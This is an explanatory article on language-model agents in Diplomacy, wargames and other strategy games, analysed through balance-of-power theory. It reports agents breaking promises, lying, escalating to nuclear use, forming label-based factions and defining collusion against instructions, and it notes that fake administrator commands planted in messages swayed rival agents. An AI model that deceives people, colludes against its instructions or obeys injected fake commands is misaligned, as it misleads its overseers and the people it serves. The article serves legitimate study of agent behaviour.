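# Alliance, betrayal and balancing by language-model agents in strategy games

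## The games, and what would count as balancing

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that repeatedly receives a description of a situation and replies with an action or a message. Researchers have had these agents play strategy games, often against one another, and observed how they treat allies, rivals and promises. Software and prompts, together called a harness, turn the game position into text for the model and turn its reply into a move.

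Many of these experiments bear on whether players stop a rival that pulls ahead, a question that scholars of international relations have argued over for decades. They use "balancing" to mean acting to check the strongest or fastest-rising player, either by allying against it or by building up one's own strength. How much sense balancing makes depends on what a game rewards, and the board game Diplomacy shows why most clearly.

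### How Diplomacy works

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy for seven players. Each controls one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia or Turkey. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), 34 provinces on the map are supply centres, and each centre supports one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centres and everyone else with three, which leaves twelve unowned. A player who reaches 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. Balancing should prevent this result, which is called a solo win.

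Every turn opens with negotiation. Players may talk openly or in private and say anything they like, and no agreement is binding. Each player then secretly writes orders for all of its units, and everyone reveals their orders at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighboring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. After every second turn, players recount their centres and add or remove units to match, so a player who gains a centre can soon add a unit. The only luck in the game is the draw for countries at the start.

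Diplomacy is called full-press when players can negotiate freely and no-press when they can't send messages. Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) note in *Richelieu*, a paper on a Diplomacy agent, that most earlier AI work used no-press, where players can signal only through their moves. Versions for language models limit the number of messages. In *AI Diplomacy*, a tournament that the online media company Every runs between models, each agent may send up to five messages per negotiation phase, either to one player or to all.

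Players need allies because of the rules of combat. All units have the same strength, a province holds only one unit, and an attacker must be stronger than the defender to enter. Suppose a German army in Burgundy has orders to hold, and France orders its army in Marseilles to move there. The attack fails because the strengths are equal. If France also orders its army in Gascony to support the attack, the attack has a strength of two against one, so the army from Marseilles enters Burgundy and the German army must retreat or disband.

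Germany can respond by having an army in Munich support Burgundy. That makes it two against two, and a tie leaves the defender in place. France now needs a third unit within reach, but it has only a handful of units and other borders to watch. An English army in Belgium could support France's attack, or an Italian army in Tyrolia could attack Munich, which would cut Munich's support even if the attack failed. In both cases a foreign player decides the battle for Burgundy. If England promises support but orders its army to hold instead, France finds out only when the orders are revealed and its attack has failed.

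### Crises and votes

Some of the evidence comes from crisis simulations rather than Diplomacy. In these, agents represent governments in a confrontation and choose actions turn by turn, either against other models or in response to a series of scenario messages. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes the second format. Researchers can score a run on an escalation ladder, a ranked list of actions from concessions to nuclear war. A simulation need not have a victory condition like Diplomacy's 18 centres, so an observer has to decide from the scenario which government is ahead.

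In a vote-out game, several agents talk and then vote to remove one player each round until one or a few remain. Players hold no territory, and a player is strong when it has reliable allies and few enemies. The closest equivalent to balancing is a joint vote against the front-runner.

### The claim that states balance, and its rivals

The best-known argument for expecting balancing comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding book of the school called neorealism. States live in what Waltz called anarchy, with no ruler above them to enforce promises or rescue the losers. A state that wants to survive therefore must not let another grow strong enough to dominate it. Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) sums up the two responses Waltz expected. Rivals either copy the leader's methods and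 build up their own power (internal balancing) or form a coalition against the leader (external balancing). Waltz thought this tendency was strong enough to make lasting domination by one state nearly impossible.

Waltz set only two conditions for balancing, anarchy and units that wish to survive. Diplomacy clearly meets the first. The second is harder to judge for language models, because an agent's wish to survive in a game may be only an instruction in its prompt.

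Stephen Walt amended the theory in *The origins of alliances* (1987), arguing from a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 that states balance against threats rather than power alone. In his account, the threat a state poses depends on its power, nearness, offensive capability and apparent aggressiveness. States can also bandwagon, which means siding with the strong or dangerous state. Walt considered this a form of giving in and found it much rarer than balancing.

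Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that this definition left out most cases. States often join the stronger side even when nothing threatens them, because they want a share of the gains. On his account, balancing and bandwagoning have different goals, since states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get what they want. The distinction applies well to Diplomacy, where a small power may help the leader carve up a third player out of fear or to gain territory, and its orders would look the same either way.

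A state can also pass the buck, which Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, describe as trying to free-ride on other states' balancing, either to avoid the burden or to end up stronger while the others weaken each other. Their main example is the 1930s, when some British and French leaders could hope that Germany and the Soviet Union would exhaust each other. Before 1914 the great powers had made the opposite mistake and tied themselves to reckless allies. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to beliefs about war. Leaders who think attackers have the advantage expect an ally to fall quickly and rush to its side, while leaders who trust in defense feel they can wait. Since ties in Diplomacy favor the defender, their argument suggests that players will wait more often than they rush to help an ally.

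"Balancing" can be used loosely, and the strictest definition is the most useful for reading game logs. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system. A state that allies with the front-runner against a local rival is bandwagoning, whatever it says about the rival. By that standard, most alliances in Diplomacy are not balancing, because they aim to take centres from whoever is nearby.

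### How often real states balanced

Human history is the natural comparison for the agents, and states in it have balanced less reliably than Waltz's theory suggests. Waltz drew his evidence from Europe and the global system that grew out of it. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked at older and non-European systems and found eight counterexamples, among them the states that failed to stop Assyria, the Hellenistic kingdoms that failed to stop Rome, and the Warring States of China, which fell to Qin. The companion book by Kaufman and colleagues uses a broader survey of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press, it found that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and that Europe was exceptional because it never had a single dominant power.

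The historical evidence is mixed. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of three historical systems with three great powers each, found that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. A system can end in domination even though its members tried to prevent it, so Kaufman and colleagues ask separately whether states took balancing steps and whether the balance held. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a scholar's summary of a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the strong form of the theory is inconsistent with the evidence. A weak form might be consistent with it, but only if the theory no longer links what states do to how the system ends up.

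Diplomacy meets two of the conditions that Kaufman and colleagues associate with domination. The first is that a conqueror can quickly turn captured land into more power. In Diplomacy, a captured centre supports a new unit within the year. The second is that no new great power can enter from outside to restore the balance, as Russia and the United States did in modern Europe. Diplomacy never has more than seven players. If the historical argument is right, a leader in the game should be hard to stop.

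### Twelve centres against twenty-two

Suppose one player holds 12 centres and the other six share the remaining 22, say 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. The leader needs six more to win. Together the others have 22 units to its 12, so they could stop it if they cooperated. None could do so alone, since the leader outnumbers even the largest of them by more than two to one.

The value of stopping the leader depends on how the game scores a draw. In Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), a game ends either with a solo win or with an agreed draw that all survivors share equally. If a solo win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a draw among seven survivors is worth 1/7, or about 0.14, to each. If the leader reaches the 18 supply centers needed to win, the other six receive nothing, so all six gain from stopping it.

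They do not gain equally from doing the stopping. Suppose it takes three of the six to hold the line, and a player who sends its units to the front runs a one-in-three risk that a neighbor overruns its empty home centres before the draw. A fighter's expected share is then two-thirds of 1/7, or about 0.10. (This ignores the slightly larger shares that survivors would get if somebody dropped out.) One player's prospects look like this:

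| How many of the other five fight the leader | Value of fighting | Value of staying home |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three or more | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A player should fight when exactly two others are fighting, because its units then decide the outcome, but it does better to stay home when three or more others are fighting. No player knows which row applies until the orders are revealed. Write *q* for the chance that exactly two others fight and *s* for the chance that three or more do. Fighting is then worth (2/21)(*q* + *s*) and staying home is worth (3/21)*s*, so fighting pays only if *q* is more than half of *s*. A player therefore has less reason to help against the leader when it is more confident that enough others will fight.

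Under these assumptions, two outcomes are stable. Either three players fight the leader while the other three pass the buck, or nobody fights and the leader wins. Kaufman and colleagues take this problem from the economics of collective action. A balance of power benefits everyone, including those who do nothing to maintain it, so too little balancing happens. The theory also suggests that the leader's neighbors are the most likely to fight, because they are likely to be attacked next and have the shortest distance to travel. Much of the negotiation in the game is about which three players will fight.

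If a draw is worth nothing, every figure in the table falls to zero, and the only reason to stop the leader is the hope of winning the game later. The player with five centres may have that hope, but a player with three may have practically none, and then it has no stake in whether the leader wins. If only two of the six still have a real chance, self-interest will not lead a third to join the fight against the leader. Staying out would then be a sensible response to the scoring, even if it looked like a failure to balance.

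Other scoring rules change the incentives. The 2023 rulebook allows a game to end after a fixed number of turns, with victory going to whoever has the most centres. Holding the leader at 12 is then useless unless somebody overtakes it, so its rivals must take centres back. If an experimenter scores agents by their final number of centres, the rule rewards bandwagoning, because a power that grows from three centres to five by helping the leader has improved its result even if the leader wins. Under strict win-or-draw scoring, helping the leader reach 18 scores nothing, and an agent that does it either has misjudged the position or is pursuing something other than the stated goal.

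### What an observer would have to count

A game log can hold three kinds of evidence, which often conflict: the attitudes an agent expresses, in its private reasoning or in answer to a question; the promises it makes to other players; and its moves. Jensen and colleagues tested attitudes with a benchmark that describes situations involving alliances and asks a model to recommend either balancing or one alternative, such as bandwagoning or buck-passing. The benchmark measures what a model advises in a single reply, and an agent that must guard its borders and receives messages from its neighbors every turn may act quite differently.

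Betrayal means acting against a promise or an ally, so identifying it requires comparing a promise with a later move. Guan and colleagues' agent does this by checking another player's statements in a given turn against that player's actions and the resulting position, then marking the statements as truthful or not. The method works best on specific promises, such as "Belgium will support you into Burgundy this spring", because vaguer statements, such as "I value our friendship", are consistent with almost any order.

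Balancing is harder to establish, because players attack their neighbours anyway and the leader is often a neighbour. In the example above, a power holds three centres and the leader holds 12 of the other 31. If that power attacked foreign centres at random, about 39 percent of its attacks would hit the leader. Evidence of balancing would be a clearly higher share, or a share that rises as the leader grows, after correcting for who borders whom. It also helps to set in advance the size at which a player counts as the leader, since the threat is easier to spot once the game is over.

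Internal balancing is also easy to misidentify. An agent that arms every turn, whether or not anyone is leading, is just accumulating power. Arming counts as balancing only if it responds to the leader's rise. The final result is weak evidence in either case, because a game can end without a solo win when time runs out, and a leader can win despite a determined coalition.

Collusion is coordination that whoever set the task did not ask for and that serves the agents' own ends or harms others. An alliance in Diplomacy is not collusion, because alliances are part of the game. A faction is a group of agents that agree with and support one another more than they do outsiders. It is colluding only if its members also depart from their instructions in this way. An observer therefore needs to see the agents' prompts as well as their moves to tell whether they are colluding.

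| Conduct | Stated attitudes | Promises | Actual moves | Innocent explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Names the leader as a danger to be checked | Offers a truce or a joint attack in order to stop the leader | Attacks the leader, or supports attacks on it, more than borders and chance would produce; or arms faster as the leader grows | An ordinary border war; arming that would have happened anyway |
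| Bandwagoning | Describes the leader as a useful partner, or as too strong to resist | Offers the leader help in return for safety or spoils | Supports the leader's moves, attacks its targets or votes with it | Failure to notice who is ahead |
| Buck-passing | Agrees that somebody should stop the leader | Urges others to fight and stays vague about its own part | Keeps its units at home, or takes centres elsewhere, while others face the leader | No unit within reach; no stake in the result |
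| Betrayal | Plans to break its word (evidence of intent, though a broken promise counts without it) | Makes a specific commitment to a particular player | Gives an order that contradicts the commitment, or attacks an ally | A misread map; an illegal order; a deal that both sides had dropped |
| Collusion | States an aim outside the task, or a wish to hide the coordination | Agrees with other agents to pursue that aim | Coordinates with them against its instructions, for their own ends or at others' expense | Alliances that the rules invite; copies of one model making the same choice independently |

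## Four readings of how the agents behave

Researchers who have language models fight, bargain and vote disagree about what drives the results. Some point to the situation the agents face, some to the character of the particular model, some to the groups the agents form, and others to the prompts, rules and training text. Few hold only one of these views, but the views lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one thing.

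### The situation decides

Waltz's argument about states does not depend on what kind of states they are, so it should apply to any competent player in a contest without a referee. An agent can strike first or join a coalition against a leader just because it recognizes that waiting is dangerous, even if it is not aggressive by nature.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) designed a game around this problem. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking while the others wait, peace, mutual attack, and waiting while another agent attacks. Peace is worth protecting because it may last, but an agent can be sure of avoiding the worst outcome only by attacking.

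The agents see this ranking without numbers, but adding some shows why a third player makes peace harder to keep. Suppose lasting peace is worth 6, a surprise attack 4, a mutual attack 1, and waiting while a rival attacks 0. If a single rival holds back with probability *p*, waiting is worth 6*p* and attacking is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), so waiting is better when *p* is above one-third. With two rivals, both must hold back. If they decide independently, the probability of that is *p*², so waiting is better only when *p* is above about 0.58. An agent that gives each rival a 50 percent chance of holding back should therefore wait against one rival but attack against two.

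Peace is also harder to sustain when both agents know which period is the last. In that period they have no future peace to protect, so attacking is better whatever the rival does. Both agents can foresee this, so they have no reason for restraint in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Both changes pushed all four of Chupilkin's models toward war, although the models started from very different levels of aggression. This supports the structural view, which requires only that the same change in circumstances move the models in the same direction, not that they behave identically. Chupilkin does not take the agents as a guide to how real states behave, and he does not expect every wording of the prompt to produce effects of the same size.

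His game also has no leader and no alliances, so it is relevant to pre-emption but not to balancing. Drawing conclusions about balancing from pre-emption relies on Waltz's theory. Even then, a structural theorist should expect some players to pass the buck, as in the example of 12 centres against 22.

### It depends who is playing

If the situation alone determined behavior, two competent models with identical prompts would play alike. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

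They entered models from OpenAI and Google in tournaments against ten classic strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next, while those that scored badly had fewer. A last tournament added a model from Anthropic and dropped most of the classic strategies. Altogether the models made almost 32,000 decisions and wrote a short explanation for each.

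Payne and Alloui-Cros summarized each model's style in a "strategic fingerprint", which consists of four numbers. They are the rates at which a model cooperates after each of the four possible results of the previous round. These are the fingerprints from the last tournament:

| What happened in the previous round | Claude 3 Haiku cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates |
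|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Only the opponent defected | 62.6% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Only the model defected | 64.7% | 32.3% | 15.9% |
| Both defected | 39.7% | 16.3% | 15.1% |

The models behave almost identically before any defection. After one, Claude usually offers to make peace and Gemini almost never does.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied the chance, *t*, that a match would end after each round. A match lasts 1/*t* rounds on average. Against a partner that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for good, steady cooperation earns an average of 3/*t* points. Steady defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an average of 4 + 1/*t*. Cooperation therefore earns more only if *t* is below one-half. When *t* is 10 percent, cooperation earns 30 points and defection earns 14. When *t* is 75 percent, cooperation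 earns 4 and defection earns about 5.3.

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as if it had made this calculation. It cooperated in 77 percent of its moves when *t* was 25 percent and in 2 percent when *t* was 75 percent. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate rose from 87 to 96 percent. In the 75 percent tournament, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16 in a population of 24, and GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third phase. Both models had presumably been trained on the same literature about the game, so Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization cannot explain why they played so differently.

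They describe GPT-4o mini's play in that tournament as unconditional cooperation, which is an overstatement. After an opponent exploited it, the model cooperated only 17 percent of the time, much as it had in longer matches. But most matches ended before it could retaliate, so its cooperative opening moves made up nearly all of its record. The fingerprints also come from small models that their makers have since replaced, and each tournament ran only once. Still, the two models opened very differently under the same prompt and payoffs, which is hard to explain on the structural view.

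This evidence suggests that a model's disposition is a habitual way of responding to circumstances. Gemini's reasoning typically focused on how long the match would last. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of fingerprints to Diplomacy and found that models had characteristic ways of negotiating and keeping promises, although some changed their approach against stronger opponents. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) applied the idea to simulated nuclear crises, where one model looked passive without a time limit but became hawkish under a deadline.

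This implies that whether balancing stops a leader depends on who the leader's neighbors are. If it takes three players to stop the leader, replacing one of them with a model that seldom retaliates could let the leader win.

### Agents sort themselves into groups

Agents may also favor their own kind, a possibility missing from Waltz's theory, where states have no natural friends, and from fingerprints, which describe one agent at a time. If they do, the leader's opponents have to recruit allies from players that already have loyalties. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, with 12 centres, belongs to the same group as the powers with 5 and 4. Its side then has 21 centres and everyone else has 13. Under win-or-draw scoring, the two followers would hurt their own results by helping the leader.

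What counts as an agent's own kind is in dispute. One candidate is lineage, meaning a shared company or model family. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran a vote-out game in which the eliminated players choose the winner, and found that models leaned toward finalists made by their own company. The players had anonymized names, so company labels could not have guided the votes. Perhaps models are more persuaded by arguments that resemble what they would have written, which would produce this bias without any agent knowing which players shared its lineage.

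Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, attribute factions among agents to the labels the agents see rather than to their actual model families. When the researchers told agents in mixed groups which model family everyone belonged to, the groups split along those lines. Agents also formed factions around false family names and arbitrary colors, but the factions disappeared when the agents saw no labels. Psychologists have found that people similarly favor members of their own group even when an experimenter has assigned the groups arbitrarily and nobody gains from it.

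These results conflict less than they appear to. Murphy measured a bias in a final vote, which can exist without any faction. Del Giudice and colleagues used a stricter test, which required both that agents agree more with peers who shared their label and that the network of agreement split into communities matching the labels. Their tasks were also cooperative, with no prize for any one agent, so they did not test whether loyalty to a label would survive in a game that only one player can win.

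### The experiment produces the conduct

An agent gets all its information about the game from the harness. The experimenter chooses the goal, the permitted moves, and the names and order of the players, and any of these could produce behavior that looks like strategy or character.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that escalation depends on the objectives of the game and not on the disposition of the model. In their wargame between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, the agents found ways out of the crisis until the designers gave one side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. After that, nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Unlike Payne's game, theirs began without set goals and let agents write their own moves instead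 of choosing from a menu, and they say they do not know which difference mattered.

Smaller changes may also affect how agents behave. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an existing wargame. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports that models cooperated differently depending on the prompt's language and the order in which it named the agents, neither of which affects what a player can win or lose.

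In a second version of this view, the escalation comes from the text that models learn from. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, to whom League and Dawson were responding, argue that this text is full of coercion and deterrence and has comparatively little on how crises cool down. The Decoder reports that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University and her team suspect the same cause. If the objective in the prompt causes escalation, a designer can remove that cause by rewriting the prompt. But a bias from training text would probably persist under many prompts, and it would appear in most models, since they learn from much of the same writing.

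### Where the readings meet and where they part

Structure and disposition can both explain the agents' behavior. Each model can have its own starting level of aggression, while a change in the situation raises or lowers the level for all of them. Chupilkin's statistical analysis assumes this. The two views conflict only when the same change moves two models in opposite directions, or moves one and not the other, as a shorter match did with the opening moves of Gemini and GPT-4o mini.

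The structural reading can also explain part of the evidence for the set-up reading. An objective in a prompt is an incentive, so a follower of Waltz could easily accept League and Dawson's result, since a state is more likely to fight when it has something to fight for. The useful test keeps the rules and payoffs fixed and changes only the words, for instance by calling the same move "attack" in one version and "option B" in another. If the agents then behave differently, the incentives cannot be the reason. Chupilkin objects that nobody can sample from all possible prompts and that even trivial rewording may change what the game means. A different result under one paraphrase would therefore not refute him, though a reversal under many careful paraphrases would be much harder to dismiss.

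The grouping reading also overlaps with the set-up reading, because a visible label is part of the prompt. Groups might matter while little is at stake and dissolve once a rival is about to win, in which case the grouping and structure readings would be true at different stages of the same game.

Each prediction below is based on one view alone and assumes that a loss scores nothing and survivors share a draw. The row on a third player refers to a game like Chupilkin's. "Rewording" means describing the same rules and payoffs in different words.

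| Case | Structure | Disposition | Grouping | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A player nears victory | Enough rivals turn on the leader, whichever models are playing, though some pass the buck | Some models regularly turn on the leader and others regularly do not | Outsiders turn on the leader while members of its group hold back or help it | Rivals turn on the leader mainly when the prompt stresses stopping a win |
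| A promise becomes costly | Every model breaks its word more often as the gain from doing so grows | Some models break their word more than others, and the order stays similar from game to game | Promises within a group last longer than promises to outsiders | The rate follows what the prompt says about honesty and winning |
| A third player is added | Attacks become more likely in every model | The size or direction of the change differs between models | Two agents of the same kind side against the third | The change depends on the goals and moves that the prompt describes |
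| Labels are hidden | Little changes, because the incentives are the same | Little changes, because each model keeps its style | Factions vanish if labels caused them and persist if lineage did | Factions vanish, because the prompt no longer suggests them |
| The prompt is reworded | Changes in the situation still push conduct the same way | Levels may move, but differences between models remain | Factions remain as long as the labels or lineages do | Conduct changes, unless its source is the training text |

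## Whether agents turn against a player who is winning

When a Diplomacy player reaches 12 or 14 centres, its rivals can often still stop it, and the structural reading predicts that enough of them will try. Testing this prediction requires a record of whom the rivals attacked as the leader grew, but much of the available evidence covers how agents rate each other, what they advise or how they talk. The evidence gives little sign that agents reliably unite against a leader, and in a few cases they clearly failed to.

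### How the players rate each other

The closest evidence comes from a harness that Duffy and colleagues published in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, which lets chat models play full-press Diplomacy without special training. Before each decision, the model receives a description of the board, its recent messages, its goals and its private diary. For each of its units, it also receives the legal orders and the nearest enemies and supply centres. If the model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the software prompts it again. If that also fails, the unit stays where it is.

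After each round of negotiation, every agent labels its relationship with each of the other powers as Ally (2), Friendly (1), Neutral (0), Unfriendly (−1) or Enemy (−2). An agent with two allies, one neutral power and three enemies has an average rating of −2/6, or about −0.33. The labels reappear in the agent's later prompts, so they can influence what it does next.

In the main benchmark, the model being tested always played France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other powers. Each model played 20 games, which ended in 1925 at the latest. The score adds the years France survived, its final number of centres and, if it won, the number of years left until 1925. Counting years from 1900, a France that survives to 1925 with 12 centres scores 37, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 48.

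Duffy and colleagues found that ratings fell steeply as a player gained centres, for every model except Claude Opus 4. The plot's caption describes these as the leader's ratings of its rivals. A caption in the appendix agrees, and adds that the other players' opinions "remain more neutral". The appendix also reports that the gap between the two sets of ratings widens as a player grows. The main text, however, treats the falling ratings as the rivals' opinions of the leader, which would look like balancing.

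If the captions are right, the result is nearly the opposite of balancing, because the leader increasingly treats everyone as an enemy while its rivals react less. The leader's hostility is easy to explain, since it can only get the centres it still needs by taking them from other players. On this reading, Claude Opus 4 is an exception because it did not become more hostile to the others as it grew, but this doesn't show whether they became more hostile to it.

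Even a clear fall in rivals' ratings of the leader would be weak evidence that they turn against a player for winning. A player usually grows by attacking others, and its victims would resent it whether or not they cared about its size. Ratings from powers that the leader had not yet attacked would be more useful.

Ratings also may not match moves, since an agent can call a neighbor a friend and invade it the same turn, and the models broke many of their promises. Models also use the labels differently. GPT-4o rated the other power lower than that power rated it in more than 40 percent of its relationships, while Llama 4 Maverick rated the other power higher in about 40 percent.

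Agents' ratings of one another can change even when the board stays the same. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which Turkey's rivals, all played by Mistral-Small, considered it an enemy. Turkey then had one phase of negotiation to win them over. Lies improved a rival's rating of Turkey in 11 percent of attempts, and fake administrator commands ordering the recipient to obey did so in 31 percent.

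The harness may discourage balancing. Its instructions for writing orders state the goal as "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." If an agent takes that literally, a draw is worth nothing, and small powers have little reason to stop the leader. The list of legal orders also omits support for other countries' units, which a coalition against the leader depends on, so agents have to work out those orders themselves.

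### A popular leader and a submissive neighbor

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score in the benchmark, 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, at 40.6. Both usually grew large, but the other powers rated o3 much more favorably, even when Duffy and colleagues compared the models at the same military size. This suggests that the rivals were responding to more than size.

In Walt's version of the theory, states respond to apparent aggressiveness as well as power, which can explain the difference. Kimi-K2's messages were aggressive from the start of the game. But all the rivals were copies of one small model, Devstral-Small, so the result mainly shows that this model tolerated o3 when o3 was powerful. A stronger model might have been more suspicious.

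Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's friendships also held it back by making it reluctant to attack its allies, so they ran the benchmark again without messages. In these no-press games, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), a gap that would be unlikely if the two models were equally good. In full-press games, which allow messages, its lead was only 0.65 points (p = 0.79).

This fits their explanation but does not establish it. The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.3 points without messages and 2.4 with them. The lead shrank by 2.45 points, but that change has a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Even if the change is real, Kimi-K2 may have gained more from talking than o3 lost. The comparison also doesn't show whether o3's rivals would have joined forces against it if they had liked it less.

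In one game between the two models, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Kimi-K2 helped Russia instead of balancing against it. In the fall of 1903 Turkey still had a defensible position, but Kimi-K2 agreed when Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Russia took Constantinople, moved on Ankara and eliminated Turkey by the fall of 1905. Kimi-K2 accepted defeat graciously and passed Russia information about Italy.

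Duffy and colleagues describe Kimi-K2's giving in to o3 as submission to a stronger model, and contrast it with a game in which Kimi-K2 bullied a weaker one. Kimi-K2's behavior also fits Walt's idea of bandwagoning as giving in to a threat. But these are two selected games, and the prompts identify players only by country, so Kimi-K2 could respond only to o3's messages and moves. The two models also scored almost the same in the full-press benchmark, so it is hard to say that Kimi-K2 gave in because o3 was much better.

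In an older example, agents failed to notice a threat at all. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) used a variant of Diplomacy that rewards players for keeping fewer units, and set GPT-4 agents against an agent designed to exploit them. In one game the exploiter played Germany, captured an English centre and built three new units. France assured everyone of its commitment to peace, and neither considered arming nor tried to organize a defense. The researchers discussed this game because the exploiter did especially well, so this example does not show how often such failures happened.

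Final results also suggest that agents don't effectively unite against a winning player, at least for small models. When Duffy and colleagues gave Devstral-Small their most aggressive prompt, it won nine of its ten games as France. Its rivals may have tried to stop it, but no effective coalition formed in those nine games.

### What models advise

Models favor balancing much more clearly when asked for advice. Jensen and colleagues, from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave seven models 100 scenarios about alliances. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind current ones. Each scenario appeared with many combinations of countries, and the models answered with a single letter. All seven chose balancing more than 70 percent of the time, and their rates differed by less than nine percentage points.

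The design inflates these figures. Every scenario has two options, and one of them is always balancing:

| Alternative to balancing | Scenarios | Highest possible share of all answers | Share from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagoning | 36 | 36% | 18% |
| Power maximization (seeking dominance) | 33 | 33% | 16.5% |
| Buck-passing | 31 | 31% | 15.5% |

A model that answered at random would choose balancing 50 percent of the time, far more often than any other option. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the design explains part of the high rate of balancing.

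The power-maximization scenarios also test something different, which is whether a state should seek dominance for itself. A model can advise against that without having any preference for stopping another state. Qwen2 72B chose power maximization most often, in 6.67 percent of its answers, or about a fifth of the scenarios that offered it. A model that never chose it would give 33 balancing answers in these scenarios out of every 100 overall, and would need only 37 more from the other 67 to reach 70 percent. It could balance against rising powers just 55 percent of the time and still appear to have a strong preference for balancing.

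Another problem appears in one of the published scenarios, where a single great power has dominated the world and a challenger is building up its forces. One of the challenger's neighbors has to choose between balancing against the challenger and joining it. Successful balancing would keep the dominant power in the lead, so it is unclear whether it counts as balancing under the strict definition of Kaufman and colleagues. The scenario also uses the terms of the theory, which a model could recognize from textbooks.

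A model also gives up nothing when it offers advice, unlike when it sends units to the front in the example of 12 centres against 22. It could sincerely recommend balancing in a scenario and still leave the balancing to other players in a game.

The seven models' advice was so similar that it gives little support to the idea that a model's disposition determines whether it turns against a winning player. But the similarity does not show that the situation determines this either, because the models learned from much of the same writing on international relations and may have repeated the same standard answer.

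### Facing a player with more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies how agents respond when one player has more power from the start. Four copies of the same model share a pool of money that begins at $120. In each round, every agent can take up to $30, and whatever remains doubles, up to a limit of $120. A full pool therefore refills completely if the agents take no more than half of it. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

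In the unequal versions, three agents choose first and a fourth sees their choices before making its own. The fourth agent is either a "boss", with the same $30 limit as the others, or a "king", who can take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. Compared with the version with equal players, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5 percent under a boss, 72.7 percent under a king and 87.3 percent under a king who could lie.

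The three weaker agents had no way to form an alliance, because they could not talk to or punish anyone. They could only decide how much to take before the king moved. Taking more would leave less for the king, so it could be a crude form of internal balancing. Borah recorded how often agents took more than an equal share of the amount that would keep the pool going:

| Model | Took too much among equals | Took too much under a king |
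|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.3% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 8.9% | 67.8% |
| o4-mini | 19.8% | 100% |

Four of the six models became much greedier under a king. The payoffs can explain this even if the agents had no wish to weaken the king. An agent earns one-third of what it takes plus one-quarter of what remains after everyone has moved. If it takes another $3 that would otherwise stay in the pool, it gains 1 point and loses 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25. If the king is going to take everything anyway, the agent gains the full point, four times as much. It also has no reason to save money for later rounds, because there won't be any.

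GPT-5's written reasoning fits this explanation. Borah calls it defeatist because it treated cooperation as futile when nothing limited the king. GPT-4o's weaker agents, by contrast, kept restraining themselves, and its kings left enough for the pool to last all 12 rounds in every run. GPT-4o mini's zero is weaker evidence of restraint, because its kings emptied the pool in the first round.

In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Borah also replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, and the results barely changed. The models were therefore responding to the rules rather than acting out a story about kings, which supports the structural reading. However, the two models behaved very differently under identical rules.

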